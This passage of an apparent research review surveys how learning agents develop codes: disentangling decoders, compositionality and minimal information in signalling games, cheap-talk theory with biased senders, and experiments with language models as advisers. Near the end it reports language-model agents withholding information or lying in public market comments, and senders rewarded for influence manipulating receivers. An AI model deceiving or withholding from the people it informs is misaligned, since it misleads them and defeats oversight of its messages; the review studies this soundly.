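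None of the studies with several decoders reports results for the same tasks without the communication penalty, so the different tasks or the small number of latent variables could explain part of the separation in the physical systems. Fumero and colleagues did make a similar comparison on images, where their penalties greatly improved disentanglement. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues also do not report how often a run succeeds, even after the repeated tuning that the method needs. Locatello and colleagues found that the random seed alone can determine whether variables separate, so a few successful networks show that the method can work but are little evidence of how reliably it does.

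### Labels or better experiments

Latent variables don't have to be interpreted after training if their meanings are assigned beforehand. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2024), in *Physically Interpretable World Models via Weakly Supervised Representation Learning*, train a network on camera images to output quantities such as position and velocity. The labels are deliberately imprecise. For each image, the network gets samples from a range that contains the true value, and the loss pulls each latent variable towards the average of its samples. They also supply the form of the equations of motion, leaving unknown constants such as mass or friction to be learned during training.

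Mao and colleagues tested this on a pole balancing on a cart, a lunar lander and a small racing car. The most reliable versions used discrete latent variables and compressed the image before extracting the physical quantities. Because each latent variable was named before training began, a person can read the result, but the method cannot find a variable that nobody has thought of.

*Discovering Physical Representation Languages* (Zhang and Xu, 2026), a preprint, studies how to identify the kind of quantity behind each unlabelled reading in a set of controlled experiments. For example, electric charge adds up over space, while temperature averages. Zhang and Xu prove that certain combinations of experiments determine such distinctions, except for ambiguities that no permitted experiment could resolve. Their method uses no penalty on communication.

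The choice of experiments matters here for much the same reason as the choice of decoders' tasks. To distinguish quantities that add from quantities that average, Zhang and Xu divide space into cells and then split the cells into smaller ones. If every cell splits into two equal parts, the sum of the two readings is always twice their average, so a change of units hides the difference. In their simulations of this case, the best possible guess about the kind of quantity was no better than chance. When some cells split into more parts than others, no single change of units could hide the difference, and the two kinds could be told apart.

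They also prove that no finite series of experiments can identify a law exactly if the law could be, for example, any smooth nonlinear function, because two laws can predict the same results for every experiment so far and different results for the next. Their positive results therefore depend on restricting the possible laws. The main tests recovered the structure of Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism from simulated data, including data with added noise, and a separate test did something similar for an electrical circuit.

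## Experiments with agents that invent their own signals

In the physical simulations, messages were lists of real numbers, and the loss included a penalty meant to separate them. Researchers who study emergent communication usually restrict messages to discrete symbols. Most of them use a signalling game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. *Compositionality and the lexicon in evolutionary semantics* (2026) describes the standard version, in which a sender observes one of a finite set of states and sends a signal, and a receiver guesses the state from the signal. When neural networks play, both earn the same reward for a right guess, and nobody tells them what any symbol should mean.

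Discrete symbols make training harder because, like the number of latent variables, they cannot change gradually. Some researchers use reinforcement learning, and others let the sender transmit mixtures of symbols during training but only single symbols afterwards.

### What makes a code compositional

A code is compositional if the parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning. Suppose an object is a red or blue circle or square, and a message has two symbols, each *a* or *b*.

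| Object | Compositional code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | aa | aa |
| red square | ab | bb |
| blue circle | ba | ba |
| blue square | bb | ab |

In the compositional code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. In the mixed code, the second symbol still gives the shape, but the first has no simple meaning, and a receiver needs both symbols to work out the colour. The mixed code is the discrete counterpart of storing m+q and q instead of m and q.

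Researchers often measure compositionality by topographic similarity. For every pair of objects, they count how many attributes differ between the objects and how many positions differ between their messages. Topographic similarity is the correlation between these two counts across all pairs. It is 1 for the compositional code and −0.5 for the mixed one, in which a red circle and a red square differ in one attribute but their messages differ in both positions.

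The usual game rewards both codes equally, because a single receiver reads the whole message and has to identify the whole object. There are 24 ways to give the four objects different messages, and 8 of them are compositional. With four values per attribute and four symbols, there are about 21 trillion ways, of which 1,152 are compositional, so agents that settled on a successful code at random would almost never find a compositional one. As with mass and charge, a penalty for each symbol sent would favour the compositional code if one receiver needed only the colour and another only the shape. But most signalling experiments have only one receiver, so something other than a difference in what receivers need would have to favour compositional codes.

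### Small vocabularies and an agent without memory

Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested whether limits on the channel could create that pressure. Each of their 64 objects had a colour, a shape and a style, with four possible values for each. An answering agent saw the object. A questioning agent couldn't see it but knew which two attributes to report, and in what order. In each of two rounds, the questioner sent one symbol and the answerer replied with one. Both agents earned 1 point if the report was completely right and lost 10 otherwise.

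The answerer is the sender here, and the questioner's six possible tasks resemble the tasks of different decoders. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest. The agents got all the training objects right in every setting.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers round one | New objects, both attributes right | New objects, at least one right |
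|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% | 94.9% |

With 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols, which does not help with an object that neither agent has seen. With 12 answer symbols, the agents had enough for one per attribute value but did not use them that way. The questioner conveyed its whole task in the first round, and the answerer's two replies together encoded the 16 possible combinations, so the same symbol had different meanings in different rounds and tasks. Only in the most restricted setting did each question symbol come to represent one attribute and each reply one value of it.

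An argument that is not in the paper shows why these limits work. Two replies chosen from four symbols allow 16 combinations, exactly as many as a pair of attributes has, so the replies have no room for the third attribute. Without memory, the answerer gives the same reply to the same question in both rounds, so the questioner has to ask two different questions. If the second question doesn't depend on the first reply, each of the three pairs of attributes needs its own pair of questions, and each question is used for two pairs. One question, for example, is used both for colour and shape and for shape and style. The first task leaves no room for style and the second leaves none for colour, so the reply to that question can depend only on shape.

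This is the overlapping case {x, y}, {y, z}, {x, z} again. The differences between the tasks separate the attributes, but only once the channel has no spare capacity. Kottur and colleagues used the same six tasks throughout, so their failures show that varied tasks were not enough without tight limits. Tight limits alone would not be enough either, because if the questioner always had to report all three attributes after three replies, there would be exactly one message for each of the 64 objects, and every one-to-one assignment of messages to objects would earn the same reward.

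The evidence is thin, though. The percentages fit a test of 78 cases, with six tasks for each of 13 objects. The last setting changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The answerer also received colour, shape and style as separate inputs, so unlike Poulsen Nautrup's encoder, it did not have to learn to separate them.

*Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission* (2019) reused the game and again found the best generalisation in the most restricted setting. But it calls that setting extreme, because the designer must know the smallest workable number of symbols in advance. The particle experiment had a similar weakness because its network had exactly as many latent variables as it needed.

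### Few bits or little memory

Limiting the vocabulary restricts how much a message can carry, and limiting the networks' capacity restricts how complicated the code can be. In *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning*, Resnick, Gupta and colleagues (2019) point out that these limits can favour different codes. Five shapes and five colours make 25 possible objects, so an arbitrary code needs 5 bits per message. A compositional code needs 6 bits, 3 for the shape and 3 for the colour, but an agent using it has to remember only 10 entries instead of 25.

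Their experiment used six attributes with ten values each, which gives a million possible objects. The table extends their count to codes that keep some attributes together.

| What the message encodes separately | Bits | Entries to remember |
|---|---|---|
| each whole object | 20 | 1,000,000 |
| two groups of three attributes | 20 | 2,000 |
| three groups of two attributes | 21 | 300 |
| six single attributes | 24 | 60 |

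Reducing the channel from 24 bits to 20 therefore rules out the fully separated code. When one receiver needs all the information, a shortage of bits works against separation, even though a shortage of memory favours it.

Resnick and colleagues trained autoencoders whose message was a string of 19 to 25 bits. The networks had between about 72,000 and 1.5 million adjustable parameters, and they trained each combination of network size and message length ten times. To measure compositionality, they assigned each attribute a group of positions in the message and calculated how much uncertainty about the attribute remained after reading only those positions. The score is 0 for a perfectly compositional code and 1 for a code whose positions carry no information about single attributes.

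No network solved the task with 20 bits or fewer. Larger networks needed fewer bits than smaller ones, which the researchers attribute to non-compositional codes that the smaller networks could not learn. With 24 bits, networks of every size except the smallest learned a perfectly compositional code in their best runs. This fits the idea that a compositional code requires less capacity.

The researchers also expected very large networks to memorise the training objects instead of learning a structured code. One run with 971,400 parameters and a 24-bit channel did this, getting every training object right and every validation object wrong. But such runs were rare, and the researchers never found a size above which memorising became normal, even after they reduced the attributes from six to four. They suggest that the large number of examples may have forced the networks to generalise. Limited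 capacity may help, but networks with spare capacity usually learned the structure too.

### As simple as the task allows

Minimality has better support than compositionality. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019), a sender saw an eight-digit binary number and a receiver saw only the last k digits. The sender sent one of 1,024 symbols, and the receiver then had to output the whole number. The receiver needed only the 8 − k bits it hadn't seen, but the sender could have sent all 8 without penalty.

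In successful runs, the messages carried little more than the minimum with all three training methods. The same happened when the agents sorted pictures of two handwritten digits into between 2 and 100 classes. The sender had up to 10 bits available but used close to the number needed to identify the class. It computed the answer and sent it, as an encoder can whenever it has the question.

No term in the loss rewarded sending so little information. Kharitonov and colleagues link this result to the discreteness of the channel. The more discrete the symbols were during training, the closer the messages came to the minimum information needed. Messages that started with too much information lost some as training went on, and those that started with too little gained some, which suggests that sender and receiver find it hard to stay coordinated on an unnecessarily rich code. When the receiver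 already saw all eight digits, this pressure vanished and the messages carried a good deal of information, but shuffling them did not affect the receiver's accuracy.

These results cover only the successful runs, which made up about 20% to 80% of the total, depending on the game and training method. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) later generated a wide range of artificial languages by varying the training settings. It found a correlation of 0.57 between task success and entropy (the average information per message). The paper does not call this strict minimisation and says that confirming or rejecting the earlier claim would take more work, so for now economical signalling looks like a common tendency rather than a law.

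### Success without concepts

A code can be economical because it leaves out everything a person would want to read. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt a game in which a sender and a receiver see the same two photographs of different kinds of things, such as a beaver and a bayonet. The sender knows which photograph is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver sees the photographs in random order and must pick the target. The agents received each photograph as the output of a network trained to recognise categories, so information about the categories was available to them.

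The researchers calculated how similar every pair of photographs was in the sender's internal activity, the receiver's internal activity, and the original input, then correlated the three sets of similarities. This resembles topographic similarity, but with internal activity in place of messages. Averaged over the 96 of 100 runs that succeeded, the sender's similarities correlated with the receiver's at 0.98, but each correlated with the input's at only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender, while photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input and 0.94 in the sender.

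Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise, and the agents still picked the right image 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers swapped the target in a pair of noise images, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The agents seem to have compared the two images on some low-level property instead of naming what either showed.

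In a variant meant to encourage agents to use concepts, the receiver saw different photographs from the sender's, but of the same two kinds of thing. If the sender saw a beaver, for example, the receiver saw another beaver. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and the agents' correlations with the input were still only about 0.4. Agents trained on this variant were right 87% of the time when tested on noise, compared with 83% on the game they were trained on.

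Kharitonov and colleagues explain this by the agents' tendency to send no more information than the task requires. Naming one of about 500 categories takes roughly 9 bits, while comparing the average brightness of two pictures takes far fewer. In principle a single bit is enough, since a message meaning "the brighter one" picks out one of two pictures. The signals left out what the pictures showed because the receiver did not need it to choose between them.

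A receiver with more images to choose from needs more information, but the number of images doesn't determine what kind of information it gets. In the game studied in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), the receiver chooses among 128 images, which takes up to 7 bits. The agents can still use a hash, an arbitrary code computed from low-level image content. The paper therefore looks for changes to the game and to the visual input that would encourage meaningful messages.

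### Long messages that carry little

Whether a code counts as economical also depends on what the researcher measures. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) studied message length. The sender received one of 1,000 inputs, with the most common appearing 1,000 times as often as the rarest, and could send up to 30 symbols. In human languages, frequent words tend to be short, but the agents used their longest messages for the most frequent inputs, and their messages were generally close to the maximum length. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, messages of at most three symbols, including the end marker, would have been enough to distinguish all the inputs.

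The long messages are consistent with the finding about entropy, because a message of 30 symbols carries no more than about 10 bits if there are only 1,000 possible messages. Chaabouni and colleagues traced the length to the receiver. Untrained receivers could tell long messages apart more easily, while untrained senders had no preference for them, and nothing penalized length. When the researchers added a length penalty, senders began to use shorter messages for frequent inputs.

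The later review *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) supports this explanation, reporting that the human pattern appears in simulations once researchers add a bias towards efficiency. Networks use less of whatever training makes difficult or penalises. A discrete channel makes it hard for agents to coordinate on information, but it does not penalise them for using more symbols.

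### Generalising without parts

Kottur and colleagues tested whether a code was compositional by giving agents new objects, since agents that had only memorised whole objects failed on them. This test is not reliable in general. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), by the same group that studied message length, reported that agents with a sufficiently large set of inputs learned to describe new combinations, and that how well they did so was unrelated to how compositional their code was. Kottur's 64 objects may have been too few for other kinds of generalisation to develop. The 2020 result also matches the theorem about linear decoders, in which a separated code and a mixed one give identical predictions on new data.

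The one advantage of compositional codes was that new learners picked them up more easily, even when their architecture differed from that of the original agents. The study concludes that a compositional code is more likely to survive once it has appeared by chance, but that the need to generalise does not produce one. This survival advantage depends on new learners having to acquire the code, so it would be absent when an encoder and decoders train together once and never change partners.

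A receiver may interpret whole messages correctly without using their parts. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) agrees with earlier critics that conventional signalling-game models learn no compositional signalling at all. He tests whether meanings survive replacement and forgetting. If the agents replace their word for red, a receiver that understands the parts can immediately apply the new word to every red object, while one that has learned whole messages must relearn each message about a red object. Freeborn builds models whose receivers pass the test, so the failure is not inherent in signalling games. But topographic similarity describes only the code, so a high score does not show that the receiver understands the parts.

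### Paying for information and asking for more

Instead of relying on the channel to impose economy, designers can add a cost on bits to the loss. Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, did this for discrete symbols. Their sender turns its input into a point in space, adds noise, and transmits the nearest entry in a learned codebook. A listener uses that entry to act, and a separate decoder uses it to reconstruct the sender's input. The agents maximise

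λ_U × reward − λ_I × reconstruction error − λ_C × bits,

where the bits term is the same kind of upper bound as in the variational information bottleneck. Tucker and colleagues call the first two goals utility and informativeness. In effect the sender serves two receivers, one with a specific task and one that needs a description of everything.

In one test, the sender saw a target location on a plane and the listener had to travel there. As the researchers raised the penalty on bits, the sender used fewer of its 100 available symbols, and each symbol covered a larger region. Symbols for nearby regions had nearby codebook entries. When the researchers removed the penalty and raised the weight on informativeness, the agents learned faster and earned higher rewards, although the listener's task had not changed.

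In another test, the sender saw one of 330 colours and the listener had to tell it from a second colour. In an earlier workshop version, *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022) compared the distances between messages with the perceived distances between the colours they described. The squared correlation was 0.97, against 0.76 for symbols that had no positions in space. A person who knew a few of the symbols could therefore guess roughly what nearby symbols meant.

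The 2022 conference paper also compared the agents' colour categories with those of 110 human languages. The average distance from a language to the nearest agent system was 0.16 for agents trained with all three terms and 0.42 for agents trained only for reward. The comparison favours the agents trained with all three terms, because varying the penalty gave them systems in a much wider range of sizes, and so more chances of a close match to each language.

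In a follow-up, *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*, Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024) trained 270 pairs of agents on natural photographs with different mixes of the three weights, which makes it possible to see which term matters most. The listener had to tell a target object from another object in the same photograph. The researchers then measured the mismatch between the agents' symbols and the names that English speakers gave to the objects. A mismatch of 0 would mean that the agents grouped the objects exactly as the speakers did.

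| Training goal | Mismatch with English | Difference from English in vocabulary size | Listener's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward only | 0.84 | 559 | 0.95 |
| informativeness only | 0.60 | 1,687 | 0.83 |
| low cost only | 0.99 | 381 | 0.58 |
| best mix | 0.55 | 22 | 0.72 |

The best mix put a weight of 0.98 on informativeness, 0.015 on using few bits and 0.005 on reward, so most of the improvement over reward alone came from making the sender describe the object fully. The other two weights shrank the vocabulary to about the size of the English one but reduced the mismatch only from 0.60 to 0.55. The researchers picked this mix because it matched English best, so even that reduction may be partly due to chance.

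The listener was also less accurate with the more human-like vocabulary. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained only for reward and 50% for guessing. This is to be expected from Bouchacourt and Baroni's results, because agents that only have to tell two pictures apart do best with a code made for that purpose. But in *Generalization and Translatability in Emergent Communication via Informational Constraints*, which uses the same training method, more pressure for informativeness helped agents cope with harder tasks and new inputs.

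### More receivers and different needs

*On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) reports that larger populations of agents did not develop better languages. Compositionality stayed almost constant as the population grew, and generalisation got worse. All the agents played the same game, so every added receiver needed the same information as the others, and a code that kept pieces of that information separate had no advantage. The study suggests that size may help when agents differ, and it tests differences in how fast they learn. Differences in what they need to know would be closer to Poulsen Nautrup's arrangement.

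Bandwidth limits have a clearer record of saving bandwidth than of making messages interpretable. *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication* (2019) used the information bottleneck to decide what cooperating agents should send, and reported better performance and faster learning on a limited channel. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) combined the bottleneck with a codebook of discrete messages. It reports 71.4% less bandwidth and a 181.8% improvement over agents that cannot communicate, although it tested only one artificial domain. These results show that agents can send much less and still cooperate, but they don't measure whether a person could read the messages.

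The receiver's task seems to matter more. Guo et al. (2022), in *Expressivity of Emergent Languages Is a Trade-Off Between Contextual Complexity and Unpredictability*, measured how much a code could express by how well it transferred to other games. The result depended on how complex and unpredictable the original game's contexts were. In their experiments, agents also often used fewer distinct messages than there were inputs, so the code merged inputs it could have kept apart.

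*Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021) argues that games about a single object are unlikely to produce abstract language, so it makes the sender describe a group. For the concept "red triangle", the sender sees several red triangles among other shapes, and the receiver has to pick out all of them. In a stricter version, the receiver sees different examples from the sender. A message about the brightness of one picture no longer works, because the members of the group may share only their colour and shape. The paper reports that the resulting languages reflect the compositional structure of the concepts.

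The sender cannot tell which pictures the receiver will face, just as it cannot see a hidden question, so its message has to work for all of them. But there is still only one receiver, and its need for both the colour and the shape does not favour putting them in separate symbols. None of these experiments has one receiver that must report only the colour and another that must report only the shape, with a penalty for every symbol each one reads.

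## Theory and experiments where sender and receiver want different outcomes

When the sender and receiver share a reward and the sender leaves something out of a message, the receiver probably didn't need it. This inference can fail when their goals differ. For example, a dealer who wants a buyer to overestimate the weight of a gold nugget may give a vague answer even when the buyer needs an exact one.

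### Why a biased sender is vague

Economists call messages cheap talk if they cost nothing to send, commit the sender to nothing and cannot be checked. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's. In every equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender divides the possible states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval contains the true state. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof of this result, which still holds.

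Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver chooses a number as its action and wants it to match the state. The sender, who sees the state, wants the action to be higher than the state by b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action and its ideal action.

With b = 1/20, exact reports are not stable. A sender who sees 0.40 wants the action 0.45, so it would report 0.45 to a receiver who believed it. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.05, the sender would report 0.50. Reporting only an interval can be stable, because the sender can lie only by naming a different interval, which may move the action further than the sender wants.

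The receiver's best response to an interval is its midpoint. A sender whose state lies exactly on a cut must be indifferent between the two neighbouring midpoints, since otherwise senders just to one side of the cut would prefer the other message. Its ideal action must therefore be halfway between them. For three successive cuts r, s and t, this means

s + b = ½[(r + s)/2 + (s + t)/2], which gives t − s = (s − r) + 4b.

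Each interval is 4b longer than the one before it, which is 0.2 when b = 1/20. If the first of three intervals has length ℓ, the lengths are ℓ, ℓ + 0.2 and ℓ + 0.4. They add up to 1, so ℓ ≈ 0.133 and the cuts are at about 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth interval is impossible because the increases alone would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2.

The sender can therefore use at most three messages with different meanings. Two intervals of lengths 0.4 and 0.6 also form an equilibrium, and so does "babbling", in which the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. If b is 1/4 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

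### Incentives and bandwidth

An honest sender limited to three symbols would also divide the states into three intervals, but it would make them equal.

| | Honest sender, three symbols | Biased sender (b = 1/20), unlimited symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts | 0.33, 0.67 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| Receiver's actions | 0.17, 0.50, 0.83 | 0.07, 0.30, 0.73 |
| Bits about the state | 1.58 | 1.40 |
| Receiver's average squared error | 0.0093 | 0.0159 |

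A fourth symbol would let the honest sender reduce the receiver's error, but it would not improve the biased sender's best equilibrium. This suggests testing whether limited bandwidth causes coarse messages by widening the channel. If messages stay coarse and the receiver still makes errors that finer information would prevent, bandwidth is not the cause. The test requires measuring the receiver's errors.

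The biased sender's three messages carry few bits and are easy to read. Each one means that the state lies in a particular range, which a person who knew the true states could check. But the messages are not sufficient for the receiver, who needs the exact state. A sender can therefore use a short, legible code and still withhold most of the information that matters to the receiver.

This vagueness depends on the sender's freedom to lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with games of "verifiable disclosure", in which a sender can withhold information but cannot misstate it. Suppose the dealer must either put the nugget on an accurate scale or stay silent. If buyers assume that unweighed nuggets have average weight, every dealer with a heavier one gains by weighing it. This lowers the average of the unweighed nuggets, so more dealers weigh theirs, until only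 the lightest nuggets are left. Under these assumptions, buyers can eventually infer a nugget's weight from the dealer's silence.

### One sender and two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a strategic counterpart of Poulsen Nautrup's network, with one sender, S, and two receivers, Q and R. There are two possible states, and each receiver wants to choose the action that fits the true state. If Q acts correctly, the sender gains v₁ in state 1 and v₂ in state 2. If R acts correctly, the sender gains w₁ and w₂ respectively. A wrong action brings the sender nothing, so if one of these values is negative, the sender would rather deceive that receiver in that state.

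In private, the sender can credibly tell Q the truth only if v₁ and v₂ are both nonnegative, and can credibly tell R the truth only if w₁ and w₂ are both nonnegative. In public, one statement reaches both receivers, so only the sums v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ need to be nonnegative. The numbers below illustrate the five cases that Farrell and Gibbons distinguish.

| Case | v₁, v₂ | w₁, w₂ | Credible to Q in private | Credible to R in private | Credible in public |
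|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| One-sided discipline | 3, 3 | −1, −1 | yes | no | yes |
| Mutual discipline | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | no | no | yes |
| Subversion | 1, 1 | −3, −3 | yes | no | no |
| No communication | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | no | no | no |

A firm that reports its profits to both bond raters and a trade union may be a case of mutual discipline. Whatever its actual profits, it wants the raters to believe they are high and the union to believe they are low, so neither can trust what the firm says in private. If it reports publicly, a lie that pleases one audience hurts the firm with the other, so it may do best by telling the truth. Letters of recommendation illustrate subversion, since the writer may be less honest if the candidate will read the letter.

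Farrell and Gibbons proved that if the sender would be honest with each receiver in private, it would also be honest in public. Their result does not hold in every larger model. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allowed three types of sender and found cases in which private messages can carry information but no public message is credible. This could happen, for example, if the sender is willing to tell each receiver a different part of the truth, since a public statement would give both parts to both receivers.

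A sender may also prefer to stay silent even when the receiver would believe it. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion. Each employee will stay if the chances look even, but will leave on learning that the other has been chosen. Announcing the choice truthfully would make one of them leave, so a boss who wants to keep both says nothing and withholds the information the employees most need.

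*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, a laboratory experiment by Battaglini and Makarov, found that people conveyed more information in games with a truthful equilibrium than in games where babbling was the only equilibrium. Adding a second receiver changed how the sender and the first receiver communicated. *Going Public* (2026) analyses a principal who tests a project and then needs several agents to accept it. When messages are private, a principal who wants the project to go ahead will always send each agent the most persuasive one available, so an agent's vote cannot depend on the message. Public messages can produce every outcome that private ones can, and sometimes more.

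When the encoder and decoders share one loss, a filter that keeps the charge from the collision decoder changes only how much is communicated. When their interests conflict, closing a channel can also change whether the remaining messages are true. Under mutual discipline, for example, the sender reveals the state in a public message to both receivers but would convey nothing through private messages to each.

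### Negotiation between self-interested agents

These results describe equilibria, and learning agents may not reach one. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained pairs of neural networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. The pool held up to five of each, and each agent had its own hidden value, from 0 to 10, for each type of item. The agents took turns proposing a division for 4 to 10 turns, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest proposal. If they didn't agree, both got nothing.

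Cao and colleagues varied what the agents could see of each other's turns. One channel showed the proposal, which bound the proposer if the other agent accepted. The other carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were cheap talk. When the proposal channel was closed, agents had to accept or refuse a division they could not see. Self-interested agents were rewarded for their own gains, and prosocial agents for the sum of both agents' gains. The table gives the share of the highest possible joint reward that the agents earned, averaged over 20 training runs.

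| Agents | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Self-interested agents did not benefit from communicating through symbols alone. Their messages consisted mostly of a single repeated symbol, and the two agents alternated, apparently at random, in who took everything. This code would score highly on a measure of economy alone, since it uses almost no information. But prosocial pairs used the same channel to reach nearly the best joint result, which shows that the agents did need information about each other's values.

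Cao and colleagues say this agrees with Sobel and Crawford, whom they read as predicting no communication once interests differ by a finite amount. That reading is too strong, because some communication is possible in the uniform example for any b below 1/4. Cao and colleagues also suggest that their agents failed partly because they could not remember earlier games and so could not punish a partner for lying.

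### Varying the degree of conflict

*Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) tested partial conflict directly, in a game played on a circle. The sender and receiver each had a target point, and the experimenters set the angle between the targets anywhere from 0° to 180°. Each agent's loss was the distance in degrees between its own target and the point the receiver chose. Without communication, each agent's average loss is 90°. When the targets are 180° apart, the two losses always add up to 180°, so one agent can gain only at the other's expense.

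The agents learned to communicate under partial conflict, but they communicated less as the angle between their targets grew, with almost no communication from about 120°. A simple calculation suggests why. A receiver that knew its own target's location would go there, leaving the sender with a loss equal to the angle between the targets. Honest communication therefore gives the sender a lower loss than silence only when that angle is below 90°.

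The interval argument instead predicts that no stable interval code exists at any angle above zero. If the receiver's target is always offset from the sender's in the same direction around the circle, the intervals would have to keep growing, or keep shrinking, all the way around, which is impossible. Learning agents can evidently exchange useful information without reaching this kind of equilibrium.

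The same paper revisited the negotiation game and could not reproduce the earlier result for the symbol channel. One of the two agents learned to mask its messages. The paper's explanation is that communication emerges only if both agents benefit from it. After a small change to the game, self-interested agents did communicate.

Experimenters also need to distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the sender influences the receiver in a way that harms the receiver. According to the review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), some researchers reward a sender for how much its messages change other agents' behaviour. A successful lie also changes behaviour, so this reward alone does not favour honest messages. Experimenters also can't assume that a receiver uses the information in a message. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe,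 Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes agents whose messages revealed their own next action but had no effect on the other agent.

The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) describes work suggesting that competition between teams can favour compositional codes. However, the sender and receiver within each team still want the same outcome.

### A code that keeps moving

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replaced Crawford and Sobel's sender with a learning algorithm. The algorithm tried out messages and kept a running estimate of each message's payoff in each state. The receiver always knew the sender's current code and responded optimally. With no conflict of interest and 21 possible states, the algorithm achieved at least 98% of the benefit of full revelation, even if its first messages were meaningless.

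With biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the code never settled. Calvano and colleagues proved that learning does not converge to any equilibrium unless the bias is very small. In their simulations, the sender used one or more shared messages for the highest states and kept changing its messages for the lower ones. It gradually switched each low state to the message of a state above it, since that raised the receiver's action. The message it had used for the lowest state then appeared only when the sender tried messages at random, so the receiver treated it as uninformative and chose an intermediate action. The sender preferred this action for states near the middle, so it began using the message for them, and the cycle repeated.

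Both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium with fixed intervals, but this depends on the receiver always knowing the current code. A person who had worked out what each message meant would soon find those meanings outdated, and Calvano and colleagues suspect that a receiver who learns more slowly than the sender would get less information.

The same patterns also appeared when each state had a natural name and either the sender faced a small penalty for departing from it or some receivers took messages literally. The algorithm tended to use the natural names. These changes tie messages to words the receiver already knows, which a limit on the channel does not do, and so make the messages easier to read.

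### Language models as biased advisers

Language models start such games with a shared vocabulary. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the role of sender in the uniform example, with biases from 0 to 0.12, and collected 39,569 messages. The receiver was a statistical program that learned from these messages how to estimate the state.

The models revealed far more than the theory's best equilibrium allows. On a scale where 1 is full revelation, their messages averaged 0.96 at a bias of 0.01 and 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with equilibrium values of 0.53 and 0.18. These averages exclude Llama-3.3-70B, which ignored the required format too often. The typical message was the state plus the bias. The receiver could subtract the bias, so the sender gained nothing by exaggerating. Telling the models to maximise their payoff, or to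 be honest, made almost no difference.

This does not prove that the models are honest, because vagueness would not have helped the sender. Against this receiver, at a bias of 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.014 if it reveals the state, and would be about 0.050 if it reported only which of the two equilibrium intervals contains the state. The experiment therefore cannot show what the models would do if vagueness did help.

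When told how many equilibrium intervals to expect, the four reasoning models stated a correct one in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered a well-known formula instead of working out the answer. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash stated the true ones with any frequency, in 9% to 35% of messages.

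The analysis of these messages was also wrong at first. At the smallest bias, GPT-5.5 stated exact intervals in 80% of its messages, but the decoding program treated interval numbers and positions as values on one scale, so it reported that the sender used only two distinct messages. The researchers found the mistake by checking the text of the messages, which was legible because the models wrote in ordinary language.

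Agents in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) had a clearer motive to withhold information. They traded in prediction markets, where prices reflect the traders' estimates of an outcome, and competitors could read their public comments. These comments averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for private messages. Another language model judged whether each public comment revealed the agent's private information, withheld it or stated the opposite. When agents could see the history, the gap in length between private and public messages grew by 14.8 words, and agents withheld information or lied more often.

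Word counts are a rough measure, since people and models may write longer private notes for other reasons. Still, the judgements about withholding suggest that the public comments were short partly because the agents were withholding information. A reader who saw only those comments could mistake the omissions for efficiency.

### Which variables get through

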